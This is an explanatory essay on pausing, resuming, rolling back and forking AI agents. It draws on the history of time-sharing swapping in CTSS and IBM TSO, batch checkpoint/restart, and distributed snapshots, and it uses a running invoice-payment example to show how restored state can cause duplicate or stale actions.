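# Pausing and resuming AI agents: the precedent of time-sharing swapping and the safety of restoring saved state

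## What it means to pause a program and bring it back

Pausing a program means stopping it, saving a record of its progress, and later restarting it from that record. Time-sharing computers did this from the early 1960s. While one user sat thinking at a terminal, the machine copied that user's whole program to a magnetic drum or disk and ran somebody else's, a technique engineers called swapping. AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling software tools, also need to be paused. An agent may have to wait hours or days for a customer to reply or a manager to approve something. Keeping a machine running for it during that time makes little sense, so the people who run agents save them and restart them later. But "restart" can mean several different operations, and some of them are much riskier than others.

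### Jobs, storage and think time

A processor can work only on what is in main storage, which was made of magnetic cores in the 1960s and is made of memory chips now. Main storage is fast but expensive, so every machine also has slower, far larger auxiliary storage on drums, tapes or disks. A program in auxiliary storage cannot run until it is copied back into main storage. The old systems called one user's program and its data a job. The modern word for a running program is a process.

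Before time-sharing, programmers handed in their jobs and waited for the results. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) complained that fixing a single bug this way usually took several hours, if not a whole day. They proposed letting many people use typewriter consoles at once, with a supervisor program running each person's job for a short burst in turn. Each job in fast memory should run about every 0.2 seconds, roughly human reaction time. If n people were asking for service, each would get on average 1/n of the machine's speed.

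The arrangement works because people are slow to respond. A job has nothing to do during the think time, the gap between the computer's reply and the user's next command. *MTB-489* (1981), a technical bulletin on the Multics time-sharing system, modelled every user as either processing or thinking, and counted any delay outside the mainframe as thinking, including one caused by a slow communications line. The cause of the delay made no difference to the mainframe. This broad definition suits agents well, since an agent waiting for another company's server is as idle as one waiting for a person.

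### The state of a running program

To save a job, a system has to save its state, which is everything that affects how the job will continue. *The Abstraction* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019), a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, lists the usual parts of that state. They are the memory that the program can address, which holds its instructions and data, the registers, which are a handful of storage cells inside the processor, and the files that the program has open. One of the registers, the program counter, gives the position of the next instruction. Green Tea Press' *Processes*, from another textbook, adds the status of any unfinished input or output, such as a request for data from a disk or a network.

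In xv6, a small operating system used as an example in the Arpaci-Dusseau chapter, the record of saved registers has eight entries. Restoring those eight values to the processor, with the memory as it was, lets the program continue from where it stopped. The MIT system of 1962 already offered something similar through typed commands. *xdump* wrote the complete state of a user's stopped program to a file on that user's private tape, and *xundump* loaded the file and started the program where it had left off. Corbató and colleagues called such a program dormant rather than dead because its user could still examine or restart it.

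Unfinished input and output is hard to save because the other end of the request lies outside the program. A careful system therefore quiesces a job before saving it, which means it lets operations already under way finish and starts no new ones.

A program that is paused and resumed correctly behaves as if it had been running all along on its own processor, except that "the time between instructions is unpredictable" (Green Tea Press). This unpredictable timing hardly matters for a long calculation, but it matters a good deal for a program that looked up a price or a bank account before the pause and acts on that information afterwards.

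### The state of an agent

An agent's parts are less tightly connected than those of a process. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function that takes in a context, usually text, and returns an output. An agent wraps one or more calls to such a function in a process that can act on the world. The harness is the program that wraps these calls. It builds the context, sends it to the model and reads the output. If the output contains a request for a tool, such as a database search, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the task ends or the harness stops it. The agent usually runs commands and stores files in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container that limits the damage from mistakes. Many agents also have a stored memory, notes that the harness keeps from one task to the next.

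An agent in a company's accounts department might receive a supplier's invoice for €18,400 on Friday afternoon. It matches the invoice with a purchase order in the company's database, looks up the supplier's bank account, writes a payment instruction to a file in its sandbox and asks the manager for approval. The manager has already gone home. On Monday morning the manager approves, the harness restarts the agent, and the agent submits the payment to the bank and enters the receipt in the ledger.

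The harness has to keep the agent's conversation over the weekend, because the model does not. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to the interface through which developers call the company's Claude models, describes that interface as stateless by default, so the harness has to send the full conversation with every request. The servers that run a model do keep a KV cache, the intermediate results for text already read, but if it is lost, the model only has to read the text again, which takes time and money. Anthropic is also testing message threads, which keep the conversation on its own servers between requests. A thread expires five minutes after its last request and is gone within an hour of its last use, so it would not last from Friday evening to Monday.

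Only what the harness and its operators have written down survives. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, shows that it also matters where they write it. The company's engineers first put the harness, the sandbox and the session record in a single container, so when a container failed, the record was lost. They then moved the record into a separate log that the harness only adds to. Now, if a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. A failed sandbox also gets a replacement built from a standard recipe. The replacement would have the right software but not Friday's payment file, unless somebody had saved that file separately.

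| Part of the state | Where it sits | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the conversation | The harness's log or database | The invoice, the purchase order, every tool result |
| Position in the task | The harness | Waiting for the manager's answer |
| Files and running programs | The sandbox | The payment instruction |
| Stored memory | Files or a database that the harness reads | A note on how this supplier numbers its invoices |
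| KV cache | The model's server | Replaceable at a cost |
| Credentials | Often a vault outside the sandbox | Access to the bank's payment service |
| Records of outside services | The bank, the ledger, the approval system | Whether anyone has already paid the invoice |

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local state from remote state. The company can copy local state, such as the files and processes in its own sandbox. The bank's records are remote state, which the agent can read or change only through the operations the bank offers. Every checkpoint, a saved record from which a system can restore an execution, has a recovery boundary between the state it restores and the state it leaves unchanged. A payment is an external effect because it changes something beyond that boundary, so restoring the agent does not bring the money back.

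Unlike the job of 1962, an agent also has no real equivalent of the program counter. The harness may record that the agent is waiting for an approval, but the model generates the next step after that from the context, and it may generate a different step if given the same context again. After a long enough pause, the agent may also have to resume on a different model, because Anthropic retires old models and requests to a retired model fail.

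The other difference is that the saved record may contain responses the model never wrote. Anthropic tells developers to return the model's earlier responses unchanged, and during tool use it requires this for the blocks that hold the model's reasoning and tool requests. But in the same guide, it also allows developers to write earlier "assistant" messages themselves. The model doesn't remember Friday, so it can't check the log it receives on Monday against its own memory, and anyone able to edit the log over the weekend can change the history the resumed agent acts on.

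### Resuming, rolling back and forking

Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint on Friday evening, after the request for approval has been sent but before anyone has answered it. Someone can do at least three things with that checkpoint.

Suspending and resuming the agent means stopping it, saving its latest state and later continuing from that state. On Monday the harness loads the checkpoint, adds the manager's answer to the context and carries on. Because the agent has done nothing since the save, the restored state records all of its actions, and the bank receives only one payment instruction.

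Suppose the bank accepts the payment on Monday, but the ledger system crashes before the agent has entered the receipt. An operator restores the Friday checkpoint to recover. The saved file is still the same, byte for byte, but this is a rollback because the checkpoint is older than the agent's latest state. The restored record contains no payment, so when the agent finds the approval it is waiting for, it proceeds to the payment step as if for the first time. Unless something outside the agent detects and blocks the duplicate payment, the supplier ends up with €36,800.

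Rolling back to a saved state also differs from replaying the steps that followed it, though people often confuse the two. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, separates them. Each trial starts from a fresh restoration, which must pass checks on such things as recorded tool outputs, database values and state hashes (short fingerprints computed from the data) before the model may act. A replay can diverge from the original run, for instance at a command that depends on the network. In the payment example, even after a perfect restoration, the agent may word the payment reference differently the second time. A bank that looks for duplicates by comparing references would then miss the duplicate payment.

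A fork starts two or more continuations from one saved state. The finance team might do this on purpose, to compare paying the invoice at once with asking to pay in instalments. It can also happen by accident, if two copies of the harness pick up the manager's answer and each loads the Friday checkpoint. Each continuation would be a correct resumption on its own, but because both carry the same approval, together they could pay the invoice twice.

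Products divide up these operations in ways that a developer may not expect. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents on Claude, resuming adds to an existing session, while forking copies the history into a new session and leaves the original as it was. Both apply only to the conversation, not to the files. A developer who forks the payment agent in its working directory gets two conversations that share one payment instruction, which either can overwrite. A separate feature, described in Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, returns files to an earlier state, but it tracks only changes that the agent made through particular editing tools. The PLANARIAN system of Guo and colleagues does almost the opposite. Its rollback restores files and running processes and tries to reverse changes in remote services, but it deliberately leaves the conversation alone so that the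 agent keeps what it learned from the failed attempt.

"Resume" has no settled meaning among agent frameworks. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) compared the documentation of three widely used frameworks and found three incompatible answers to whether finished work runs again after a resume. If a company moved its payment agent from one framework to another, a resume that was harmless in the old framework could repeat a payment in the new one, without any warning from the software.

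### Exact restoration and safe continuation

Resuming a paused program raises two separate questions. The first is whether the system can restore the saved state exactly, and the second is whether it is safe to continue once it has.

The first question is about the machinery, and an engineer can often answer it by comparing the restored state with the saved one. The second depends on everything beyond the recovery boundary. As Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe to Resume?*, "Correct rollback does not imply secure recovery". A restored agent may hold facts that were never true at the same time, such as an unused approval and an invoice already paid.

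*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to look at a second supplier. Software that checks only the restored workspace may request the same approval again, or go ahead with the second supplier although payment to the first is already authorised. A better copy would not prevent these errors, because the approval and the payment authorisation came after the checkpoint was saved.

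The second question still arises when nobody rolls anything back. Over the weekend a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand, or the supplier may have closed the account that the agent looked up on Friday. Even a plain suspend and resume that restored every byte exactly would then lead the agent to send money that the company does not owe, or to send it to the wrong place. Conversely, inexact restoration can be harmless if, for example, the sandbox is lost and the agent rewrites the payment instruction on Monday with the same amount and account that the manager approved.

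The designers of time-sharing systems could focus mostly on the first question. On MIT's 1962 machine, the hardware trapped every attempt by a user's program to start input or output, and the supervisor handled all communication with the typewriters. A job therefore had few ways to change anything outside the supervisor's control, and the person it was waiting for sat at the terminal and could see what it did next.

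## Swapping idle jobs to drum and disk, 1961 to the 1970s

The MIT system of 1962 was the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS, so called because the older batch jobs could still run on the same computer. Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, date its first demonstration to November 1961, some months after Corbató, Daggett and Daley began designing it. The computer was an IBM 709 with about 32,000 words of main storage, each holding one instruction or one number. The supervisor took up 5,000 words, leaving 27,000 for users' programs, only one of which was in main storage at a time.

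### From tape to drum

Three people could work at typewriters in this first version. Each had two magnetic tapes, one for files and a "dump tape" for the program. When a turn ended, the supervisor wrote the outgoing program to its owner's dump tape and read the next person's program from theirs. The reading and writing used separate data channels, so they could overlap. Ordinary batch jobs ran as a fourth "user" whenever nobody at a typewriter needed the machine.

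This arrangement could not support many users, because each new one needed more tape drives. Over the next two years MIT moved to the faster IBM 7090 and then the 7094, added a second memory bank of 32,000 words so that the supervisor no longer took space from users, and replaced the tapes with a disk. Scherr's *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems* (1965) describes the CTSS machine at Project MAC, an MIT research programme with its own computer. That machine gained a high-speed drum later, in September 1964.

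Swapping was much faster with the drum than with the disk. The disk's mechanical arm had to move the heads to the right track, which usually took 180 milliseconds in Scherr's model of the machine, and each word then took 66.6 microseconds to transfer. The drum needed no arm, so its average delay was 8.6 milliseconds, the time for half a rotation, and each word took 8.4 microseconds. The average program that Scherr measured was 6,300 words long, so by these figures moving it one way between main storage and the disk took about 0.6 seconds, compared with about 0.06 seconds for the drum.

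### What CTSS saved while a user was thinking

A job usually left main storage because its program was waiting for a line that the user had not finished typing. According to Saltzer's *CTSS Technical Notes*, an internal guide for system programmers, the supervisor then marked the user as being in "input wait" and took the job out of the queue for the processor. The supervisor always stayed in its own bank of storage, so it could keep the characters the user typed safe in a buffer even while the job was on the drum. When the line was complete, it put the job back in the queue.

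When a program was waiting for a disk read rather than for its user, the CTSS supervisor left it in memory, because switching to another user would have taken longer than the read.

The swap file had two parts. The first, which Scherr puts at about 500 words, held the contents of the processor's registers and the status of the user's open files. The second was the core image, an exact copy of the program's part of main storage. The files themselves stayed on the disk and were not copied. Since CTSS always restored the latest image, a resumed job's record of its files matched its own last action on them.

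The swap file also belonged to the supervisor and did not appear in the user's directory, so the user could not edit it with ordinary commands or restore an old copy, as a developer with access to an agent's log can.

Users could return to an earlier state with separate commands, SAVE and RESUME, the equivalents of *xdump* and *xundump* in the 1962 version. In Scherr's sample of 110,050 commands, 6.0 per cent were SAVE and 18.7 per cent were RESUME, so people evidently started many saved images more than once. Swapping only suspended and resumed a job, while RESUME could also roll one back or fork it. CTSS kept swapped jobs and saved images in separate files, which different people controlled.

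### The onion-skin method

The simplest way to swap is to write out the whole old job and then read in the whole new one. CTSS avoided some of this copying. Every user's program began at location zero, so loading a smaller program overwrote only the bottom of a larger one. The supervisor wrote out only as many words of the old job as the new one would displace, and left the rest in place above it. Saltzer's notes call this the "onion-skin" algorithm. The memory-protection hardware stopped the running job from touching what remained of the old one. Scherr adds that CTSS allowed up to four partly displaced programs at once.

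Saltzer illustrates the method with four users, A to D. A's program has 20,000 words, B's 12,000, C's 5,000 and D's 15,000. A's program is in main storage at the start.

| Next to run | Written to the drum | Read in | Left above the running job |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12,000 words of A | 12,000 words of B | 8,000 of A |
| C | 5,000 words of B | 5,000 words of C | 7,000 of B, 8,000 of A |
| D | 5,000 words of C, 7,000 of B, 3,000 of A | 15,000 words of D | 5,000 of A |
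| A | 15,000 words of D | 15,000 words of A | Nothing |

The supervisor moves 94,000 words in all, about a tenth fewer than the 104,000 it would have moved by copying every program completely. The entire difference comes from the top 5,000 words of A, which never left main storage.

Saltzer acknowledged that the gain in this kind of sequence was small. It was much larger when a few people with small programs interrupted one large batch job. If a 2,000-word program displaces a 30,000-word one, the supervisor writes out only 2,000 words of the larger program and later reads them back. At the drum's speed, each transfer takes about 17 milliseconds, instead of 252 for the whole program.

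### How large programs earned their swaps

Swapping in a job is wasteful if it then runs only briefly. The 1962 paper dealt with this by tying the length of a program's turn to its size. The supervisor kept several queues, numbered by level from 0, and always served the lowest-numbered queue that contained a program. A program at level ℓ could run for 2^ℓ quanta, or basic slices of processor time. If it had not finished by then, it moved to the end of the queue at level ℓ + 1, where its turns would be less frequent but twice as long.

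A program's starting level depended on two quantities. One was w_p, the number of words in the program. The other was w_q, the number of words that the machine could swap out and in during one quantum. Dividing the first by the second gives the time needed to swap the program, measured in quanta. The program's first turn had to last at least that long, so its level had to satisfy

2^ℓ ≥ w_p / w_q.

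The disk described above takes 66.6 microseconds to transfer a word, and each word must be transferred twice, once in each direction. For a quantum of half a second, ignoring the time to position the heads, w_q is 0.5 ÷ (2 × 0.0000666), or about 3,750 words.

| Program size | Swap time in quanta | Starting level | First turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 seconds |
| 7,000 words | 1.9 | 1 | 1 second |
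| 14,000 words | 3.7 | 2 | 2 seconds |
| 28,000 words | 7.5 | 3 | 4 seconds |

For each doubling in size, a program starts one level higher, where it waits behind smaller programs but runs longer when its turn comes. Corbató and colleagues concluded that the computer would always spend at least half its time on useful work, because each run lasted at least as long as the swap it required.

The scheduler that MIT actually ran was cruder. The code that Saltzer and Scherr both print gives level 3 to a program of n words if n is at least 4,096. For smaller programs it computes

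level = 2 + log₂(n / 2,048), rounded down,

and since n is below 4,096 the logarithm adds nothing. There were thus only two starting levels, 2 and 3. With a quantum of half a second, small programs got a first turn of two seconds and larger ones four. The average program of 6,300 words started at level 3, and moving it out to the drum and back took roughly an eighth of a second, so this was generous. The code also had a remedy for starvation. A job that had waited a full minute without running moved up one level.

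The system also charged users for the time spent swapping. In the version that Saltzer describes, it charged users for loading their own programs and for writing them out. If a higher-priority user had displaced a program, that user was charged for writing it out instead. A listing from the summer of 1965, which Rose-Hulman reproduces, simplified the rule by charging the incoming user for both writing out the old program and loading the new one.

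People responded by writing smaller programs. Scherr reports that the average program size fell from 9,000 words to 6,000 in three months of 1964, and attributes the drop to a scheduling penalty on large programs.

### What swapping cost

Scherr measured CTSS during 112 hours of weekday use between December 1964 and February 1965. Users spent an average of 35.2 seconds between requests reading, thinking and typing. A request then needed 0.88 seconds of processor time and another 0.56 seconds for swapping. The processor stood idle during swapping because CTSS could not swap and compute at once.

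On these averages, swapping programs took up 39 per cent of the time the machine spent serving users. This overhead was high, but giving a single user the whole computer would have wasted more time, because the processor would have been busy for only 0.88 seconds in every 36, or about 2.4 per cent of the time.

The same figures give a rough limit on how many people the machine could serve. In each 36.64-second cycle, a user needed 1.44 seconds of machine time, including swapping. About 25 users would therefore fill the machine's time if their requests were perfectly spaced. If swaps had taken no time, the limit would have been about 41. Scherr noted that CTSS users felt the difference between 20 and 30 people on the system much more than the difference between 10 and 20. During working hours, the system had an average of nearly 28 users.

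Shorter turns could make the system slower to respond. Scherr simulated 25 users who took turns in simple rotation. The average response took 7.3 seconds with two-second turns but 10.7 seconds with half-second turns, because the machine had to swap much more often. With the CTSS scheduler, the average was 7.0 seconds. The best result, 5.1 seconds, came from a simulated version that loaded the next program while the current one was running.

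If swapping and computing can fully overlap, the slower of the two limits how quickly a system can handle requests. With 0.88 seconds of computing and 0.56 seconds of swapping per request, the limit was the processor, and a faster drum would not have let the system serve more users. If each request had instead required moving an average program to the disk and back, at 0.6 seconds each way, the disk would have needed 1.2 seconds per request, and a faster processor would have made little difference. The 1962 paper had estimated that a disk-based system could guarantee service to only four users with programs of the largest size, with a wait of up to 32 seconds for even a trivial reply. Its estimate for the fastest drums of the day was 120 users.

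### A swap in IBM's TSO

By the early 1970s swapping was a commercial product. IBM's Time Sharing Option (TSO) added terminals to MVT, a version of the operating system for its System/360 computers that ran several batch jobs at once in separate regions of main storage. An operator could assign one or more of these regions to time-sharing. Each then served many terminal users but held only one user's job at a time. In its guide to the system, IBM (1972) described the following swap procedure for when a job had to wait for its terminal.

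1. The system quiesced the job and saved the information needed to restart it.
2. As part of this, it removed most of the job's control blocks from the system's queues. Control blocks are the operating system's own records about a job, such as what it is waiting for.
3. It wrote these control blocks, together with the contents of the job's region, to a swap data set, a file on drum or disk prepared for the purpose.
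4. It read another user's job into the same region and gave it a slice of processor time.
5. Once the first user had replied and the job's turn came round again, the system read the job back into the region and continued it from the point where it had stopped.

If the job used up its time slice before it needed the terminal, it was swapped in the same way.

Quiescing mattered because input and output devices run independently of the processor. If the system swapped out a job that was waiting for a record from disk, the disk would still deliver the record to the agreed location in memory, which by then would hold part of another user's program. Corbató and colleagues had listed this hazard in 1962. CTSS dealt with it by letting only the supervisor start input and output, and TSO by making sure the job's activity had stopped before anything else took over its region.

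The system also had to save the program's control blocks. If it had saved only the region, it would have restored the program's instructions and data but lost the record of its requests to the operating system. An agent has a similar problem when somebody saves its files without the harness's record of the approval it is waiting for.

IBM's guide requires the system to halt the job "in such a way that the job is not aware of it". This was a sensible standard for the jobs of the time, because an ordinary program had no instructions for dealing with an interruption. An interruption was therefore safe only if it changed nothing the program could detect.

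For an agent, the same condition can do harm, because a context restored exactly as it was on Friday contains no sign that the weekend has passed. An operator will often want to restore the agent's state exactly and also let the agent know that it was paused.

TSO could halt jobs invisibly partly because it excluded difficult cases. Terminal jobs could not use certain telecommunications methods, and most commands did not support data on tape or in files spread over several disks. TSO also ignored terminal jobs' requests for checkpoints, which IBM offered batch jobs for restarting after a failure.

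### Why a job went back to the same place

TSO read a job back into the region it had left, and CTSS loaded every program at location zero. Neither system could put a job wherever there was room, because a program that has started running contains many memory addresses that are correct only if everything is where it was.

Moving a program before it starts is easy. Its file marks which words are addresses, so a loader that places the program 10,000 words further up can add 10,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, those marks are not enough, because it has computed new addresses and left them in registers, in tables and among its data. A register containing 12,400 might hold the location of a table or the amount of an invoice, and the supervisor cannot tell which from the number. It must add 10,000 if the number is an address, but doing so to an invoice amount would make the program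 give a wrong answer with no sign of error. Corbató and colleagues made this point about the accumulator, the register in which the 7090 did its arithmetic, when they explained why the loader's marks could not help a supervisor move a running program.

System/360 programs had the same difficulty, though it was less obvious. Their instructions mostly gave a location as a short distance from an address held in a register, which made the instructions themselves easy to move. But the program had loaded that register with an actual storage address and might have copied the address elsewhere. The operating system's control blocks also pointed to places inside the job's region. Returning the job to its original place kept all these addresses valid without anyone having to find them.

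This made both systems less flexible. A TSO job that was ready to run had to wait for its own region even if another was free, and CTSS could never hold two complete programs in main storage at once.

A hardware relocation register lets the supervisor move a program without changing anything inside it. The register holds a number that the processor adds to every address the program uses. Suppose a program's table is at location 1,200 when the register contains zero. If the supervisor moves the whole program up by 10,000 and puts 10,000 in the register, the program still uses address 1,200 and the processor fetches 11,200. The CTSS computer had this feature, and the 1962 paper gave better storage allocation as an expected use, but three years later Scherr found that every program still started at zero. Saltzer explained that the existing method was simple and that MIT would devise a better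 one when time permitted.

Virtual memory extended the idea by replacing the single number added to every address with a table. The processor looks up each address in the table, which maps fixed-size blocks of the program, called pages, to their locations in main storage. The pages don't have to be adjacent, and some can stay on the drum until the program refers to them. IBM built one System/360 model, the 67, with this kind of hardware. *Time Sharing Supervisor Programs* (Alexander, 1969) compares four systems, two of which, CP/67 and TSS/360, were IBM systems for that machine.

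Under virtual memory, a job could return to different physical locations because a table mapped its virtual addresses to them, but the virtual addresses had to stay the same. Agents depend on fixed names in much the same way. A restored sandbox can be on a different machine, as long as the payment file is still at the path recorded in the agent's conversation.

### Swapping and IBM's "rollout/rollin"

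Many early writers used "roll-out" and "roll-in" to mean swapping a job to auxiliary storage and back. But IBM also used "rollout/rollin" as the name of an MVT option that had nothing to do with idle terminal users.

Each batch job under MVT requested a region of a certain size when it started. If it later needed more space, the rollout/rollin option first searched for unused main storage. If there was none, the system could write another job out to auxiliary storage and lend its region to the job that needed more. When the borrowing job released the space, the system read the evicted job back in.

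Rollout evicted a job because another job needed its storage, even if the evicted job was in the middle of a calculation. TSO instead swapped a job out because it was waiting or its turn was over. IBM's guide lists rollout/rollin among the facilities unavailable to terminal jobs. The TSO swap is therefore a nearer ancestor of today's idle-agent suspension than MVT's rollout.

### Unix, and leaving a job where it was

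Unix, which Bell Labs developed in the 1970s on much smaller computers, also swapped whole processes to disk. Its swapping routine selected the ready-to-run process that had been on disk longest. If there was no room for it in main storage, the routine wrote another process to disk, starting with those waiting for something slow, such as a person at a terminal. Several processes could share main storage, so Unix did not have to swap every time it switched from one to another. On machines with memory-mapping hardware, a process could return to a different physical location in main storage.

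This was a change from the earliest version of CTSS, where every change of user meant a swap. As main storage became cheaper, an idle process could often stay there without taking space another user needed. The operating system then had to determine whether a wait would be long enough to justify moving the process.

IBM's MVS, the successor to MVT, later added logical swapping. When a terminal user's job began to wait, MVS could stop scheduling it, as if it had been swapped out, but leave its pages in main storage. If the user replied soon, the job carried on without a transfer from disk. If the wait went on too long, or other jobs needed the space, MVS physically swapped the job out. The permitted wait varied with the demand for storage, so a job could stay in storage much longer on a quiet machine than on a busy one.

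Scherr's data from the 1960s show why this distinction is useful. The average think time was 35.2 seconds, but the waits varied enormously. In 12 per cent of cases there was no wait, because a program had issued the next command itself. Another cluster of waits lasted less than two seconds, mostly because the user had only to press the carriage return. Swapping a job out during such a short wait means writing it to disk and almost immediately reading it back, while the user waits for both. But when a job starts to wait, the system cannot tell whether the user is about to reply or has gone to lunch. Logical swapping delayed the decision until it was clearer how long the wait would be.

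## What checkpoints could not restore, 1960s to 2024

The jobs that TSO swapped out were idle but had not failed. For batch jobs, IBM offered a separate service, checkpoint/restart, which let an operator restart a job from a saved point after the job or the machine failed, instead of repeating hours of work. Much of the service's manual, IBM's *OS Advanced Checkpoint/Restart* (1972), concerns what a restart did not restore.

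### IBM's conditions for a checkpoint

Programmers chose where to take checkpoints by writing an instruction called CHKPT into the program. When the program reached it, the system copied the program's area of main storage and some control information to a file on tape or disk, and the program carried on. A job that failed an hour later restarted from that point and repeated the hour's work. Every such restart therefore rolled the job back, whereas a swapped program always continued from its latest state.

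A program could detect that it had been restarted. It continued at the instruction after CHKPT, as it had the first time, but one register now contained 4 instead of 0. The program could test that register and branch to code that recovered whatever the restart had lost. TSO could hide a swap from the job because the rest of the system kept running and kept its records of locks and timers current, but a checkpoint had to work even after the whole system had failed and those records were gone.

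| Part of the job | IBM's rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the operator | The reply must arrive before the checkpoint | After a failure the console no longer has an open question for anyone to answer |
| Timer | It must run out before the checkpoint | The system does the counting, outside the program's storage |
| Subtasks | All must end before the checkpoint | The checkpoint covers a single task |
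| Locks on shared resources | The program must request them again after a restart | The system takes them away when the failed job step ends |
| Printer's character buffer | The program must load it again after a restart | The buffer belongs to the printer and is not in main storage |
| System information that the program has copied | The program must fetch it again after a restart | It may have changed |
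| Storage borrowed through rollout/rollin | No checkpoint while the job is using it | It lies outside the job's own region |

IBM explained only the rules on locks and copied system information. The other reasons in the table are inferences from how the system worked.

A batch program could not take a checkpoint while it was waiting for an operator's reply. That rule is awkward for agents such as the payment agent, which is waiting on Friday evening for a manager's answer. TSO would save a job that was waiting for a person, but its swap file was for a system that stayed up. An agent that waits over a weekend has to be saved during the wait and restored even if the server restarts, which may well happen before Monday.

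IBM also warned programmers not to write a new checkpoint over the previous one, since a failure during the write would leave them with neither. A program could alternate between two files instead. If a programmer accidentally gave two checkpoints in a sequential file the same name, the system did not detect the duplicate, and a later restart by that name used the older checkpoint because it found that one first.

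Even the restarts that IBM called automatic needed an operator's permission, and a program could cancel its restart request to avoid restarting twice from the same checkpoint. Under one of IBM's newer systems, according to *OS/VS Checkpoint/Restart* (1975), somebody also had to re-enter the password for every protected file that had been open, so a saved job did not keep its access to those files.

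### Files that had changed since the checkpoint

A checkpoint recorded the job's position in each open file but not the file's contents. On a restart, the system returned each file to its recorded position. This was enough for a program that read one tape and wrote another, because it reread the same records and overwrote the output it had written since the checkpoint.

Restoring a checkpoint did not undo changes a program had already made to records in place. IBM's example is a program that exchanges two fields in every record of a file. If it takes a checkpoint after record 1,000 and fails after record 1,400, the restarted program exchanges the fields in records 1,001 to 1,400 a second time. This puts them back in their original order. The program then continues from record 1,401 and finishes without an error message, leaving 400 wrong records in the file.

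A program that wrote a fixed value into a field could repeat the work harmlessly. Engineers now call such an operation idempotent, meaning doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, while subtracting €18,400 from a balance is not. For updates that were not idempotent, IBM left programmers to either restore the old records before restarting or have the program track which records it had already changed.

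Restarting one job could also damage another job's work. Some files were small libraries, with several named members and a directory. When the system moved back to an earlier position in such a file, it deleted the directory entries for all members beyond that position, on the assumption that the failed job had written them. If another job had added members in the meantime, it deleted their entries too. IBM advised against restarting from a checkpoint where this could happen.

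Restoring a checkpoint could not rewind a printer or card reader. If a job printed directly, restarting it printed the same pages again, and the programmer received both copies. If its output went first to a disk file that was open at the checkpoint, an automatic restart could overwrite the pages written since the checkpoint, as long as they had not yet been printed.

IBM suggested a procedure for restarting programs that used card readers. The program saved a copy of the first card and counted the cards it had read before each checkpoint. After a failure, the operator put the whole deck back in the reader. The restarted program checked the first card against its saved copy. If they matched, it read past the number of cards counted before the checkpoint without processing them.

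### Saving several processes at once

A single job can stop and then save its state, but processes that exchange messages across different machines have no shared clock, so they cannot all record their states at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compared the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. Several photographers each capture part of the scene, and the parts must combine into a meaningful picture.

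Computer scientists call a set of saved states a consistent cut if every message recorded as received is also recorded as sent. A message can be recorded as sent but not received, because it is still in transit. If the programs rely on every message arriving, the system must also save the messages in transit.

Chandy and Lamport's example has two processes, p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. Suppose the token is the only permission to pay a particular invoice, and p has it. If p and q save their states without coordinating, the save can go wrong in two ways.

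- The system records p while p still has the token. Then p sends the token, and the system records the channel with the token in it. The saved state has two tokens, so after a restoration both processes could pay.
- The system records the channel while it is empty. Then p sends the token, and the system records p without it. The saved state has no token, so after a restoration neither process could pay.

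Both errors occur because the system records one of p and its outgoing channel before an event and the other after it. Let n be the number of messages p had sent when the system recorded p, and n′ the number p had sent when the system recorded the channel. A consistent state requires n = n′. In the first case n is 0 and n′ is 1, and in the second n is 1 and n′ is 0.

The marker algorithm keeps these counts equal without stopping the programs. It uses special messages, called markers, that do not affect the programs' own work.

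1. Any process can begin by recording its own state. It then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. When a process receives its first marker and has not yet recorded its state, it does so at once. It records the channel that delivered the marker as empty, and sends markers along its own outgoing channels.
3. When a process that has already recorded its state receives a marker, it records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that arrived on it after the process recorded its own state and before the marker came.
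4. Once every process has received a marker on every incoming channel, the system collects the records into one saved state.

The method requires channels that lose no messages and deliver them in order, because the marker has to separate the messages sent before the recording from those sent after it.

If p records its state while it has the token, it must send the marker before the token. The marker reaches q first, so q records that it has no token and that the channel is empty. The saved state has one token, at p. If p sends the token before recording its state, the token travels ahead of the marker. The saved state still has exactly one token, either in q's state or, if q had already recorded its state, in the channel's contents.

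The saved state may be one that never existed. Suppose process p records its state, sends its marker and then sends a message M. Process q then sends an unrelated message M′ before p's marker reaches it. The saved state shows M′ as sent and M as not sent, although M was sent first. Neither message depended on the other, so they could have been sent in the opposite order. Chandy and Lamport proved that a state saved this way could always have occurred in a possible run that starts and ends in the same states as the actual one. Their proof swaps neighbouring events whenever the first happened after its own process's recording and the second happened before its own process's recording. No message can connect such a pair, because a marker would have arrived ahead of it. Once all such pairs are swapped, the run passes through the saved state.

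If processes that exchange messages save their state without coordinating, one failure can force them all back to their starting points and undo all their work. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the domino effect in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | Q sends a message to P |
| 9:15 | P saves a checkpoint |
| 9:20 | P sends a message to Q |
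| 9:25 | Q saves a checkpoint |
| 9:30 | Q sends a message to P |
| 9:35 | P saves a checkpoint |
| 9:40 | P sends a message to Q |
| 9:45 | P fails |

P goes back to 9:35, before it sent the 9:40 message. Q has received that message, so Q must go back to 9:25. That undoes Q's 9:30 message, which P had already received by its 9:35 checkpoint, so P goes back to 9:15. This undoes the 9:20 message and sends Q back to 9:00, which undoes the 9:10 message and sends P back to 9:00 too, so all three checkpoints are useless.

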